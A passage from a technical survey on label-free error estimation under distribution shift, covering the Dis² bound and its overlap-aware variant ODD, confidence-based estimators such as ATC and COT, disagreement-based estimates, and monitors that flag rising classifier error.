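Suppose the old and new hospitals both supply many patches of ordinary fatty tissue, and nobody could tell the two sets apart. The critic's training loss falls if it agrees with ĥ on such a patch from an old hospital, and also if it disagrees with ĥ on one from the new hospital. It cannot do both, because it assigns the same class to nearly identical features. If these patches are equally common in both domains, the critic's choice of class for them does not affect the discrepancy, since each extra disagreement on the source cancels one on the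 target.

With two classes, let m be the critic's logit for ĥ's class minus its logit for the other class. Leaving out constants, a source patch adds log(1 + e^(−m)) to the loss and a target patch adds log(1 + e^m). The sum is smallest at m = 0, so training pushes the critic towards being undecided, where small sampling variations can tip it towards either class. Mishra and Liu call the objective unstable in this region and say that the critic usually ends up agreeing with ĥ a little less there than it could have.

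Mishra and Liu think this wastes information. ĥ was trained on many labelled examples from the overlap, so it should mostly be right there, and a classifier trained on labelled target data would probably make similar predictions there. A critic that contradicts ĥ in the overlap therefore gives a labelling that is unlikely to be true. Mishra and Liu don't object to Dis² where the domains share no inputs, and their variant, ODD (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy), changes only how the method treats the overlap.

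### Splitting the discrepancy in two

The overlap set contains the inputs whose density exceeds the threshold α in both domains. α must be above zero because a bell curve never reaches zero, so α = 0 would put every input in the overlap. The next table shows how the set changes with α for Mishra and Liu's two bell curves, again with standard deviations of 2.

| α | Overlap set | Share of each domain inside it |
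|---|---|---|
| 0 | everything | 100% |
| 0.01 | −1.9 to 1.9 | 28% |
| 0.02 | −1.3 to 1.3 | 18% |
| 0.05 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.07 | empty | 0% |

The size of the overlap depends heavily on α, and no single value of α suits every problem, because densities change with the units of measurement. The overlap also includes inputs that are much more common in one domain than the other. For α = 0.02, the target density at the overlap's right-hand edge is about seven times the source density.

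*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* had already used a density threshold to separate harmless differences between domains from dangerous ones. The paper counts an input as a problem only if its source density is below the threshold and its target density is at or above it. In one example, the source covers the whole target but has a different shape. In a second, the source leaves part of the target uncovered. A standard distance between distributions was larger in the first example, even though that is the only one where the source labels determine the target labels. The threshold measure was 0 in the first example and 0.33 in the second.

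ODD uses its overlap set to divide up the disagreement between two classifiers. Let ε_T,in(h, h') be the share of all target inputs that lie in the overlap and on which h and h' disagree, and let ε_T,out(h, h') be the share that lie outside it and on which they disagree. The two add up to ε_T(h, h'), and the source works the same way. The discrepancy then splits into an overlap part and a non-overlap part:

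Δ_in(h, h') = ε_T,in(h, h') − ε_S,in(h, h')

Δ_out(h, h') = ε_T,out(h, h') − ε_S,out(h, h')

Δ(h, h') = Δ_in(h, h') + Δ_out(h, h')

Mishra and Liu give the name ODD to Δ_out.

### The assumptions and the bound

ODD replaces the single assumption of Dis² with one for each region. The overlap assumption is that ĥ errs no more in the overlap on the target than on the source:

ε_T,in(ĥ, y*) ≤ ε_S,in(ĥ, y*)

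The non-overlap assumption is the one from Dis², restricted to the other inputs. There, the trained critic h' has to imply at least as large a rise in error as the true labelling does:

Δ_out(ĥ, y*) ≤ Δ_out(ĥ, h')

If both hold, and one true labelling y* applies in both domains, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_Ŝ(ĥ) + Δ̂_out(ĥ, h') + the concentration term from Dis²

The proof starts from the same identity as the proof for Dis², with the discrepancy of the true labelling split in two:

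ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + Δ_in(ĥ, y*) + Δ_out(ĥ, y*)

The overlap assumption states that Δ_in(ĥ, y*) is at most zero, so removing it can only raise the right-hand side. The non-overlap assumption allows us to replace Δ_out(ĥ, y*) with Δ_out(ĥ, h'). This leaves

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ_out(ĥ, h')

and only the step from whole distributions to samples remains. A target sample contributes 1/n_T if it lies outside the overlap and the critic disagrees with ĥ on it, and 0 otherwise. A source sample outside the overlap contributes between −1/n_S and 1/n_S, as in Dis². A source sample in the overlap contributes 1/n_S if ĥ is wrong and 0 if it is right, which is a narrower range. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives the same concentration term as before, provided that the analyst fixes the overlap set, as well as both classifiers, before she measures anything.

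The proof in Mishra and Liu's appendix is different, and one of its steps does not follow. It bounds the target error by the source error plus the critic's whole discrepancy, Δ(ĥ, h'). It then splits this discrepancy and drops the part within the overlap, Δ_in(ĥ, h'), on the grounds that the overlap assumption makes it zero or negative. But that assumption concerns only ĥ and the true labelling, y*. The critic could well disagree with ĥ on 3% of source inputs and 8% of target inputs within the overlap, which would make Δ_in(ĥ, h') positive. The theorem still holds because the argument works when we apply the assumption to y*, whatever the critic does in the overlap.

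The overlap assumption can fail because it compares shares of all inputs, so it depends on where in the overlap ĥ makes its mistakes. Mishra and Liu see no reason for ĥ to disagree with the truth more on the target than on the source in a region where both have plenty of examples. That is right only for any single input, which ĥ gives the same class wherever it came from. If ĥ is wrong only between 0.5 and 1 in the bell-curve example, the assumption is false, because that stretch holds 1.7% of the source and 5.3% of the target. The bound can then be too low by up to 3.6 points. If the mistakes were all between −1 and −0.5, the assumption would hold. A classifier trained on source data will tend to make its mistakes where source examples are scarce, which in the overlap means on the target's side.

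The analyst can at least examine this before relying on it. Source inputs in the overlap have true labels, so she can estimate ε_T,in(ĥ, y*) using the density-ratio weighting used under covariate shift. In the example, the ratio averages about 3 over the stretch where ĥ is wrong, so weighting raises the estimate from 1.7% to 5.3%. The estimate depends on the accuracy of her density ratios, but these are far less extreme in the overlap than elsewhere.

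### The same critic gives no gain

Mishra and Liu concede that, for a given critic, their bound does not improve on Dis² in theory. The two limits differ only by Δ_in(ĥ, h'), the critic's overlap discrepancy. If this is negative, as the appendix supposes, ODD's limit is higher.

In the hospital example, the critic disagreed with ĥ on 200 of 5,000 old patches and 1,550 of 5,000 new ones. Suppose 120 of the disagreements in each domain fall in the overlap. These cancel, leaving disagreements on 80 old patches and 1,430 new ones outside the overlap. The discrepancy there is 0.286 − 0.016 = 0.27, the same as the full discrepancy, so the limit is still 40%.

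ODD gives a smaller limit only if it selects a different critic. Suppose the analyst retrains with less weight on disagreement in the overlap, and the new critic disagrees with ĥ on only 10 patches from each domain in that region. Outside the overlap, it disagrees with ĥ on 60 old patches and 1,160 new ones. Its non-overlap discrepancy is 0.232 − 0.012 = 0.22, and the limit falls to 0.08 + 0.22 + 0.048, or about 35%.

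This is a better limit if the true error is 33%, but only the old one holds if the error is 38%. The analyst has already found a critic with a non-overlap discrepancy of 0.27, and under the rule in Dis² she would keep it. The ODD theorem gives her no reason to discard it either, since the non-overlap assumption is safest for the critic with the largest Δ_out. Her reason for discarding it has to be Mishra and Liu's informal one, that a critic which contradicts ĥ in well-covered regions is not a credible candidate for the truth and so should not set the limit elsewhere.

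### Training the critic with a domain classifier

Mishra and Liu think the analyst should ideally estimate both densities and choose the smallest α for which the overlap assumption holds on held-out data. But densities are hard to estimate for inputs with hundreds of features, and held-out data may be scarce where a reliable error estimate matters most, so they use a domain classifier's uncertainty instead.

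The procedure, which they call Algorithm 1, goes as follows:

1. Train a domain classifier, labelling source inputs 0 and target inputs 1. On real data, Mishra and Liu use a three-layer network on the same features or logits as the critic, with equal numbers from each domain so that it does not simply favour the larger one.
2. For each target input x, record s(x), the probability that the domain classifier assigns to "target".
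3. Record the class that ĥ predicts for every source and target input.
4. Start the critic as a copy of ĥ, so that it agrees with ĥ everywhere, and choose which of its parameters to train.
5. Compute the average cross-entropy on the source, as in Dis². Then multiply each target input's disagreement logistic loss by s(x), take the average, and add the two averages together.
6. Adjust the critic to reduce this sum, and repeat step 5 until it stops falling.

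The only change from the Dis² objective is the factor s(x). It gives a target patch nearly full weight if the domain classifier confidently assigns the patch to the new hospital, and little weight if the patch looks like an old one.

Mishra and Liu present the factor as a soft version of a yes-or-no rule that would remove overlapping target inputs from the disagreement loss. The soft version avoids a sharp cut-off and does not use α, but it does not reproduce the overlap set in the theorem. With a perfect domain classifier, an input equally common in both domains has s(x) = 0.5, so it keeps half its weight where the definition would give it none. Inputs outside the set usually lose some weight too. Because step 5 averages over all target inputs without rescaling, lower weights also reduce the target's influence relative to the source's. If the average s(x) is 0.7, the reward for disagreement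 is on average 30% smaller, so training pushes the critic less strongly to contradict ĥ across the target inputs. Mishra and Liu note that the probabilities may also be inaccurate, since the procedure does not calibrate them on held-out data.

The definition of Δ_out excludes the overlap in both domains, but the training loss discounts only target inputs. Mishra and Liu do this on purpose. If the loss also gave no weight to source inputs in the overlap, its terms would no longer conflict there, but the critic could assign any labels in that region. Keeping the source at full weight makes the critic agree with ĥ there. For a simple critic, this also somewhat limits disagreement just outside the overlap, because a straight boundary that follows ĥ's boundary through the overlap cannot move far from it immediately beyond.

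The argument for treating the domains differently is reasonable, but discounting the source inputs made almost no difference to the accuracy of the estimates on their real datasets. The mean absolute error of the predictions was 0.1244 with discounting and 0.1224 with the source at full weight, which they do not consider a significant difference. They attribute this to the critics being linear, because ignoring a few samples hardly changes which linear critic training selects.

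### The synthetic study

Mishra and Liu generated 4,000 datasets with two features and two classes to show the effect of overlap on its own. In each, the source and the target are bell-shaped clouds of points with random centres and shapes. A random overlap factor between 0 and 1 sets how far the target's centre moves towards the source's. At 0 it does not move, and at 1 the two centres coincide, though the clouds may still differ in shape.

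A point (x₁, x₂) belongs to class 0 if

x₁ ≤ cos(a·sin(b·x₂) + c·e^(d·x₂) + (x₂² + 2x₂ − 5)/2) + noise

and to class 1 otherwise, with a, b, c and d drawn at random for each dataset. Some of the resulting boundaries are simple and others extremely convoluted. Each domain has about 2,000 training points and 1,250 validation points. The classifier under test, the critic and the domain classifier are all small networks with three layers, 16 units wide. Mishra and Liu trained a critic for Dis² and another for ODD on every dataset, then averaged the results within 20 bands of the overlap factor.

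As the overlap grew, the Dis² critics began to disagree with ĥ on the source, while the ODD critics continued to agree with it. Even when the domains overlapped heavily, the Dis² critics still disagreed with ĥ substantially on the target, and the ODD critics disagreed much less. ODD's accuracy bound was therefore closer to the true target accuracy, and its advantage increased with the overlap. The flaw that Marchant and colleagues found in the Dis² objective for three or more classes cannot explain this difference. With two classes, optimising the objective does lead to the largest discrepancy, given unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

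These results support Mishra and Liu's description of how the critics behave, but they are weaker evidence that the lower error limits are safe. Each band's figures are averages over about 200 datasets, and the average limit can be consistent with the average accuracy even if the limits fail on many of those datasets.

Mishra and Liu also found that each critic's full discrepancy differed from its non-overlap part by less than 0.01%. They interpret this as support for the overlap assumption, and they add in an appendix that the overlap term should be negligible in most practical cases even without that assumption. But they measured this difference for the critics, whereas the assumption is about the true labelling. They could have tested the assumption directly on synthetic data, where the true labels are available, by comparing ĥ's mistakes in the overlap across the two domains.

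The same finding fits poorly with their explanation of why ODD does better, which is that it selects an optimistic critic "without compromising disagreement in the unseen target region". If the overlap part is close to zero for both critics, the Dis² critic's larger discrepancy must come almost entirely from outside the overlap, as in the hospital example. So the critic trained for Dis² scored higher on Δ_out than the critic trained to maximise Δ_out. ODD's limit was closer to the truth on these datasets because the Dis² critic had more discrepancy than it needed, and ODD lost some of the excess outside the overlap, where the bound still depends on discrepancy.

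### Toxic comments

Mishra and Liu also tried both methods on text, using CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They used the comments tagged as mentioning Black people as the target and the rest as the source, and balanced the classes so that guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was a linear model on features from BERT, a pre-trained language model. Each class had about 27,000 training comments and 4,500 validation comments.

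| | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Source, measured | about 75% | about 25% |
| Target, measured | about 65% | about 35% |
| Target, Dis² limit | about 58% | about 42% |
| Target, ODD limit | about 63% | about 37% |

Both bounds held, and ODD reduced the gap to the true error from 7 points to 2. That improvement is large for someone deciding whether the classifier is usable. The result comes from a real distribution shift in a field where nobody had tried Dis² before, but it covers only one classifier and one shift.

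The 2-point gap may be too narrow. If Mishra and Liu measured the limits on 9,000 validation comments per domain, with the δ of 0.01 that they use throughout, the concentration term, which allows for finite samples, is about 3.6 points. Without it, ODD's predicted error is about 33.4%, below the true 35%. The ODD critic's discrepancy would then be about 8 points, while the error rose by 10, so at least one of ODD's two assumptions was probably false and its limit held only because of the concentration term. The Dis² critic's discrepancy would be about 13 points. With a much larger sample, the Dis² limit would still have held, but ODD's would have been slightly too low.

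## Estimates and alarms that do without a bound

In the worked example, Dis² gave an upper limit of 40% on a tumour classifier's error, but the true error could have been anywhere below that. Many researchers prefer an estimate that is usually within a few percentage points of the true error, even if it is sometimes too low. A hospital could use such an estimate to choose between two classifiers or to judge whether retraining is worthwhile, while a limit of 40% is often too loose for either. Other researchers want only a warning when the error has risen.

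### Estimating the error from confidence

A network converts its logits into a probability for each class, and its confidence in a prediction is the probability of the class it chose. The network is calibrated on a domain if its confidence there matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Average confidence (AC) relies on this match to estimate the target error as 1 minus the mean confidence on target inputs.

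Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so analysts usually correct them first with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out source data. In tests by Garg and colleagues on natural variants of ImageNet, this cut AC's mean absolute error from 18.1 points to 6.0. But the correction uses only source labels, and a network calibrated on the source is rarely calibrated on a shifted target.

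Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the measured source error and adds the drop in confidence:

estimated target error = source error + (mean source confidence − mean target confidence)

With DoC, ĥ may be overconfident, as long as it is overconfident by the same amount in both domains. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) introduced the method after finding that average confidence alone was unreliable, but that the difference in average confidence between the domains was informative for several kinds of shift. If temperature scaling works perfectly on the source, the source error equals 1 minus the mean source confidence, so DoC and AC give the same estimate.

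Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts low-confidence predictions instead of averaging confidence. The analyst picks a confidence cutoff so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below the same cutoff.

Suppose she has ten labelled source patches, of which ĥ gets two wrong, and ten unlabelled target patches. The confidences of ĥ, in descending order, are:

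- Source: 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.85, 0.60
- Target: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62

The mean confidence is 0.92 on the source and 0.88 on the target, so AC estimates an error of 12%. DoC adds the 4-point drop to the source error of 20% and gives 24%. For ATC, a cutoff of 0.90 works because two source patches fall below it, matching the two source mistakes. Four target patches fall below 0.90, so ATC estimates an error of 40%. The three estimates differ by up to 28 points, and without target labels she cannot tell which is closest.

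ATC requires only that the number of low-confidence patches match the number ĥ gets wrong on the target, as it does on the source; they need not be the same patches. Garg and colleagues proved that the two counts match in a simple model with two features. One feature determines the label, and the other tends to accompany it, as a scanner artefact might accompany tumours. If the shift changes only how often the artefact accompanies tumours, ATC recovers the target accuracy of a classifier that relies partly on the artefact. If the reliable feature also covers a narrower range on the target, so that the clearest cases disappear, ATC can overstate the accuracy.

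In their experiments, ATC was two to four times as accurate as the earlier methods. Its errors were largest on the BREEDS benchmarks, when the target contained subtypes of a class that were missing from training, such as huskies when the only dogs in training were golden retrievers. On Nonliving-26, one of these benchmarks, ATC was off by 18 points or more on average. On Living-17, another BREEDS benchmark, fitting DoC to labelled examples of other shifts reduced its error on new subtypes from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC was off by 10.2 without any such fitting.

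### Using the expected mix of classes

If a classifier calls every patch at the new hospital a tumour with 99% confidence, AC estimates its error at 1%, and ATC with a cutoff of 0.90 estimates it at 0%. But if half the patches at the old hospital were tumours and the proportion at the new one is similar, the classifier must be wrong about half the time. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into an estimator, confidence optimal transport (COT), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*.

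COT assumes that each class is as common in the target as in the source. It assigns one label to each target input so that the labels match the source's class proportions. The penalty for each label is 1 minus the probability ĥ gave it for that input. COT chooses the labels that minimize the total penalty and estimates the error as the average penalty per input.

For the classifier that labels every patch a tumour, COT must assign "healthy" to half the patches at a cost of 0.99 each and "tumour" to the other half at 0.01 each, so its estimate is 50%. For the ten target patches listed above, suppose ĥ predicts "tumour" for eight, all except the two on which it is most confident. Five patches must be labelled healthy, so COT also assigns "healthy" to the three least confident tumour predictions. Their costs rise from 0.38, 0.26 and 0.20 to 0.62, 0.74 and 0.80, and the estimate rises from AC's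 12% to 25%.

AC is the estimate this procedure would give if every input took the label ĥ predicted. No other set of labels gives a lower estimate, so COT's estimate is never below AC's. Lu and colleagues also show that, when the assumption about class proportions holds, COT's estimate is at least half the mismatch between the predicted and true class proportions, which they call pseudo-label shift. This floor does not depend on calibration. If ĥ labels 80% of patches as tumours and only 50% are, the mismatch is 30 points, and ĥ must be wrong on at least 30% of patches.

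A second version, COTT, applies ATC's idea to the costs. The analyst chooses a cutoff so that the share of source inputs with costs above it equals the source error, then counts the target inputs whose costs exceed it. The next table gives some of the mean absolute errors, in percentage points, that Lu and colleagues measured after temperature scaling. The ATC column is for the version that scores each input by the entropy of all its class probabilities, instead of by the highest one alone.

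| Target data | AC | DoC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with artificial corruptions | 10.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 31.4 | 30.5 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| CivilComments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Some individual estimates were much worse than the averages. On Nonliving-26, ATC predicted an error of around 10% for some shifts on which the true error was close to 100%. COT and COTT avoided mistakes of that size. On CivilComments, where the class proportions differ between source and target, COTT overestimated the error. COT would also overestimate the error at a referral centre that really does see mostly tumours, because it would treat many correct predictions as mistakes.

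### A second classifier trained in the ordinary way

Another kind of estimate uses a second classifier, as Dis² does, but one trained normally. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples, and measured how often each pair disagreed on unlabelled test images. If two networks have the same error rate, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from zero, if they make identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never make mistakes on the same image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and on two similar collections, the two rates were close, with the error rate typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues call this the generalization disagreement equality (GDE).

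The equality follows if the networks are calibrated as a group. If we train many networks with different seeds and collect the patches that 90% of them call tumours, two networks picked at random disagree on such a patch with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Class-wise calibration means that 90% of these patches are tumours. A random network therefore calls a tumour healthy with probability 0.9 × 0.1 and a healthy patch a tumour with probability 0.1 × 0.9, so its error rate is also 0.18. For any share q of the votes, the disagreement and error rates both equal 2q(1 − q), so the equality holds for all patches together.

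This proof is about averages over all possible training runs. In practice one pair of networks is usually enough, and *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) describes why as an open problem. The paper also notes that the gap between average disagreement and average error cannot exceed the group's calibration error, so slight miscalibration makes the estimate only slightly wrong.

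Large miscalibration can make the estimate badly wrong. If a new stain misleads all the networks in the same way, so that only 70% of the patches in the example are tumours, the networks still disagree on 18% of them, but the error is now 34%. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when people most need the estimate. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, similarly point out that disagreement cannot reveal mistakes shared by networks with the same architecture and training data.

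The results under distribution shift were mixed from the start. Jiang and colleagues took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, trained them on one of four styles of picture and tested them on another. The equality held approximately except when going from photos to cartoons, photos to sketches or sketches to photos. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, GDE was off by 5.2 points on Camelyon17, less than any method in the table above. On Amazon reviews it was off by 17 points, while every confidence method was within 3 points.

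Unlike Dis², GDE gives an estimate rather than a bound. Suppose ĥ has a source error of 8%, and a twin trained on the same data with another seed disagrees with it on 20% of the target patches. GDE then estimates the target error at 20%. For Dis², suppose a critic trained to disagree with ĥ on the target but agree with it on the source disagrees on 45% of the target patches and 3% of the source patches. Dis² then gives an upper bound of 0.08 + 0.45 − 0.03 = 50%, plus the concentration term. With two classes and equal error rates for ĥ and its twin, their 20% disagreement is consistent with any target error from 10% to 90%.

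GDE and Dis² can be written with the same formula. If the equality holds on the source, the twin disagrees with ĥ on 8% of source patches, and putting the twin into the Dis² formula gives 0.08 + 0.20 − 0.08 = 20%, which is GDE's estimate. The methods differ in how they assume the second classifier relates to the true labelling. GDE needs the true labels to differ from ĥ about as much as a typical retrained network does, while Dis² needs them to differ no more than the worst critic the analyst can find. GDE's assumption gives a sharper estimate but fails more easily, because the true labels can differ from ĥ by either too much or too little.

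Baek, Jiang and colleagues proposed a variant in 2022 that uses many models and does not need disagreement to equal error. Across a large collection of models, target accuracy is often a linear function of source accuracy once both are transformed by the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. They found that when this holds, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the analyst can fit the line without target labels and then use it to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. For example, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6, a source accuracy of 95% gives a predicted target accuracy of about 85%.

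In this method, agreement-on-the-line, the agreement points tend to scatter when the accuracy points do, which is a useful warning sign. Camelyon17 has no such line, because accuracy at the training hospitals poorly predicts accuracy at the new one. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) found that both the accuracy and agreement lines become clearer when the models first adapt to unlabelled target data. This helps only someone willing to deploy the adapted model instead of ĥ.

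### What studies since 2025 have found

Most of the results above come from studies published between 2021 and 2023, which mainly tested image networks designed several years earlier. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve label-free scores on newer architectures as well, including two CLIP models, which learn from captioned images and can classify ImageNet photos without training on ImageNet labels. For each model, the study computed every score on many shifted test sets and measured how well a straight line could predict true accuracy from the score, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

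On the CLIP models, ATC and COT both scored between 0.96 and 0.99. ATC did far worse on some other architectures. For a ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, it scored 0.41 on corrupted ImageNet photos, while COT scored 0.96. The nuclear norm of the table of predicted probabilities (the sum of the table's singular values) did best overall, averaging 0.98 over all models and datasets, against 0.97 for COT and 0.89 for ATC. This norm is large when the predictions are confident and also spread over many classes.

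A good linear fit between a method's scores and the true errors does not make the scores accurate estimates. A method that always put the error 20 points too low would still fit perfectly, and an analyst with one hospital and no target labels could not correct the bias. Converting the nuclear norm into an error rate requires fitting a line on labelled test sets.

Deng and colleagues also used the scores to rank models on a single target, much as a hospital does when choosing between classifiers. On ImageNet, the candidates included 180 standard models and 90 that combine vision and language. ATC ranked them almost perfectly on a new set of ImageNet-style photos, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On Camelyon17, with 45 models, its rank correlation was 0.11, barely better than a random order, compared with 0.05 for DoC, 0.68 for COT and 0.77 for the nuclear norm. Scores that use the spread of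 predictions became unreliable in these tests when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, partly because some of them, including COT as Deng and colleagues ran it, compared the predictions with an even mix of classes.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) also addresses class imbalance. A network trained on few tumours and many healthy patches tends to be overconfident about healthy patches and underconfident about tumours. Fitting one temperature for both classes can make the overall confidence match the accuracy while worsening the calibration of each class. The paper's tool, MOVAL, therefore fits a separate temperature or cutoff for each class, and combines several confidence scores. This also lets it estimate quantities other than accuracy, such as sensitivity, the share of tumours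 that the classifier catches. Sensitivity matters because a classifier can be 95% accurate and still miss every tumour if only 5% of patches are tumours.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings on natural and medical images. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. MOVAL learns its corrections from source labels, so it assumes that the model's confidence for each class is wrong in the same way on the target data.

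Zang and colleagues extended the idea behind COT beyond images to radar detectors, whose surroundings change faster than anyone can label the echoes. They compare the detector's output with the class proportions in its training data, and report more accurate estimates than the other label-free methods on a public set of radar measurements. If targets suddenly became much more common than in the training data, the assumption about class proportions would fail, as it would at the referral centre.

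### Asking only whether the error has risen

A hospital that has accepted an error of 8% might not need an estimate of the error at a new site, only a warning if it is higher there. Standard tests for distribution shift do not show whether the error has risen, because many shifts are harmless. Pathology features identify the hospital so reliably that a shift detector would raise an alarm at nearly every new one. Leest and colleagues note that engineers monitor shifts in the data anyway because they lack labels, although such shifts correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

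An upper bound on the error is not much help as an alarm either. The Dis² bound rises whenever a critic can disagree more with ĥ on the target data, whether or not ĥ makes more mistakes there. The hospital wants to know whether that possible disagreement is unusually large.

In 2023, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan turned this into a hypothesis test called Detectron. The analyst trains critics to keep fitting the source labels while contradicting ĥ on a small batch of target inputs, and records the fraction of the batch on which they contradict it. She repeats the procedure on many source batches of the same size. If the critics contradict ĥ more on the target batch than on, say, 95% of the source batches, she raises an alarm. The training labels leave critics little freedom to contradict ĥ on familiar inputs, so unusual freedom on the target batch suggests that ĥ's predictions there rest on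 less evidence. The test depends on how well the critics are trained, and Marchant and colleagues later made it more sensitive by changing the loss.

Detectron has a practical drawback. Each check requires new training runs and access to the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, removed both requirements with a monitor called D3M. It works as follows:

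1. Train the classifier with a last layer that gives a probability distribution over logits for each input, instead of one fixed set. The average prediction serves as ĥ.
2. Take a batch of held-out source inputs and draw many alternative sets of predictions from that distribution. Record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with ĥ.
3. Repeat this for many source batches to learn what rates are normal.
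4. In use, compute the same rate for each batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds all but a chosen share α of the normal ones.

The monitor uses random draws instead of the trained critic, so it only has to run the network forwards. But the draws differ only in the last layer and mostly agree with ĥ, so Nguyen and colleagues add randomness to make them more varied.

They tested both methods on shifts that are known to lower accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, Camelyon17, and CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photos collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm at α = 0.10.

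| Data | Detectron, 10 inputs | D3M, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 24% | 38% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 37% | 40% | 83% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 97% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

On Camelyon17, Detectron and D3M each detected the problem most of the time from only ten unlabelled patches. With ten patches, the Dis² bound would be almost uninformative, because its concentration term would be about 48 percentage points even with 5,000 source samples. Detecting a problem therefore takes far less data than bounding the error, at least when the shift is severe. D3M's results varied more than Detectron's, and on the heart disease records with 50 inputs, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

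Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records from general internal medicine to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in the half-years that followed, and D3M seldom raised an alarm, while other detectors did so more often. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with more and more patients of other ages, its performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected this. The first result is more valuable because it tests whether the monitor avoids raising alarms when the data change without harming the model's performance.

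The guarantee covers an idealised two-class version of D3M that searches all classifiers in the hypothesis class whose source error is about as low as ĥ's. A shift counts as deteriorating if at least one of these classifiers disagrees with ĥ more on the target than on the source, which means it has a positive disagreement discrepancy. If none of them does, the chance of an alarm is at most α plus a term that shrinks quickly as the training set grows. If one does, the monitor detects the shift with high probability given enough inputs, provided that the highest disagreement with ĥ that any of these classifiers reaches on the target is above the highest that any reaches on the source.

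That condition can fail when ĥ is mediocre. If ĥ has a source error of 10%, other classifiers with the same error might disagree with it on up to 20% of the source. Suppose the highest disagreement on the target is 15%, from a classifier that disagrees with ĥ on only 2% of the source. The discrepancy is 13 points, but the monitor does not raise an alarm because 15% is below 20%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more data does not help in such cases, and they recommend training a better ĥ.

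A larger gap is that a shift can count as "deteriorating" in this sense without raising ĥ's error. Every rise in error does count as deteriorating if the true labelling belongs to the hypothesis class and is the same in both domains, because the true labelling then disagrees with ĥ more on the target. Nguyen and colleagues state that the reverse also holds when the discrepancy is at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is ĥ's source error and κ is a cap on how much the probability of any set of inputs can differ between the domains. But the discrepancy is itself such a difference, for the set of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, so it cannot exceed κ. The condition can therefore hold only if the domains are identical and there is nothing to detect. The guarantee limits alarms when no critic can disagree with ĥ more on the target than on the source, but it does not cover a shift that lets critics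 disagree more while ĥ's error stays the same. The experiment on hospital records offers some reassurance about such shifts, but no guarantee.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built an alarm for the error itself, for models that keep adjusting to new data while in use. It uses the model's confidence to compute a lower limit on the error. Suppose that on the source data, ĥ is unsure about 12% of inputs, meaning that its confidence is below some cutoff, and that it is unsure but right on 5% of all inputs. On the new data it is unsure about 30%. If it is still unsure but right on no more than 5%, it must be wrong on at least 25%. The alarm goes off when a lower limit of this kind, after an allowance for finite samples, exceeds the source error by more than a tolerance the hospital sets in advance.

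The exact assumption is a little weaker, because it allows unsure but correct predictions to become more common as long as confident mistakes offset the increase. If the assumption holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen at the start, however long the monitoring runs, so the hospital can check every day. Schirmer and colleagues report that the alarm reliably caught harmful changes and avoided false alarms across several datasets and adaptation methods. They also use the labelled source data to reset the cutoff as the model changes, so a model that has broken down altogether shows up in that data. The guarantee does not cover missed alarms, and a model that is confidently wrong only on the new hospital's patches would not trigger an alarm.

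## Where the domains overlap, does the second classifier disagree too much or too little?

Two papers from 2025 make seemingly contradictory criticisms of how Dis² trains its critic. Mishra and Liu think the critic disagrees with ĥ too much where source and target overlap, which makes the bound unnecessarily loose. Marchant and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, the Dis² loss makes the critic agree with ĥ on some overlapping inputs where disagreeing would increase the discrepancy. That can make the bound too low. To compare them, it helps to work out what a perfect critic would do in the overlap.

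### The perfect critic

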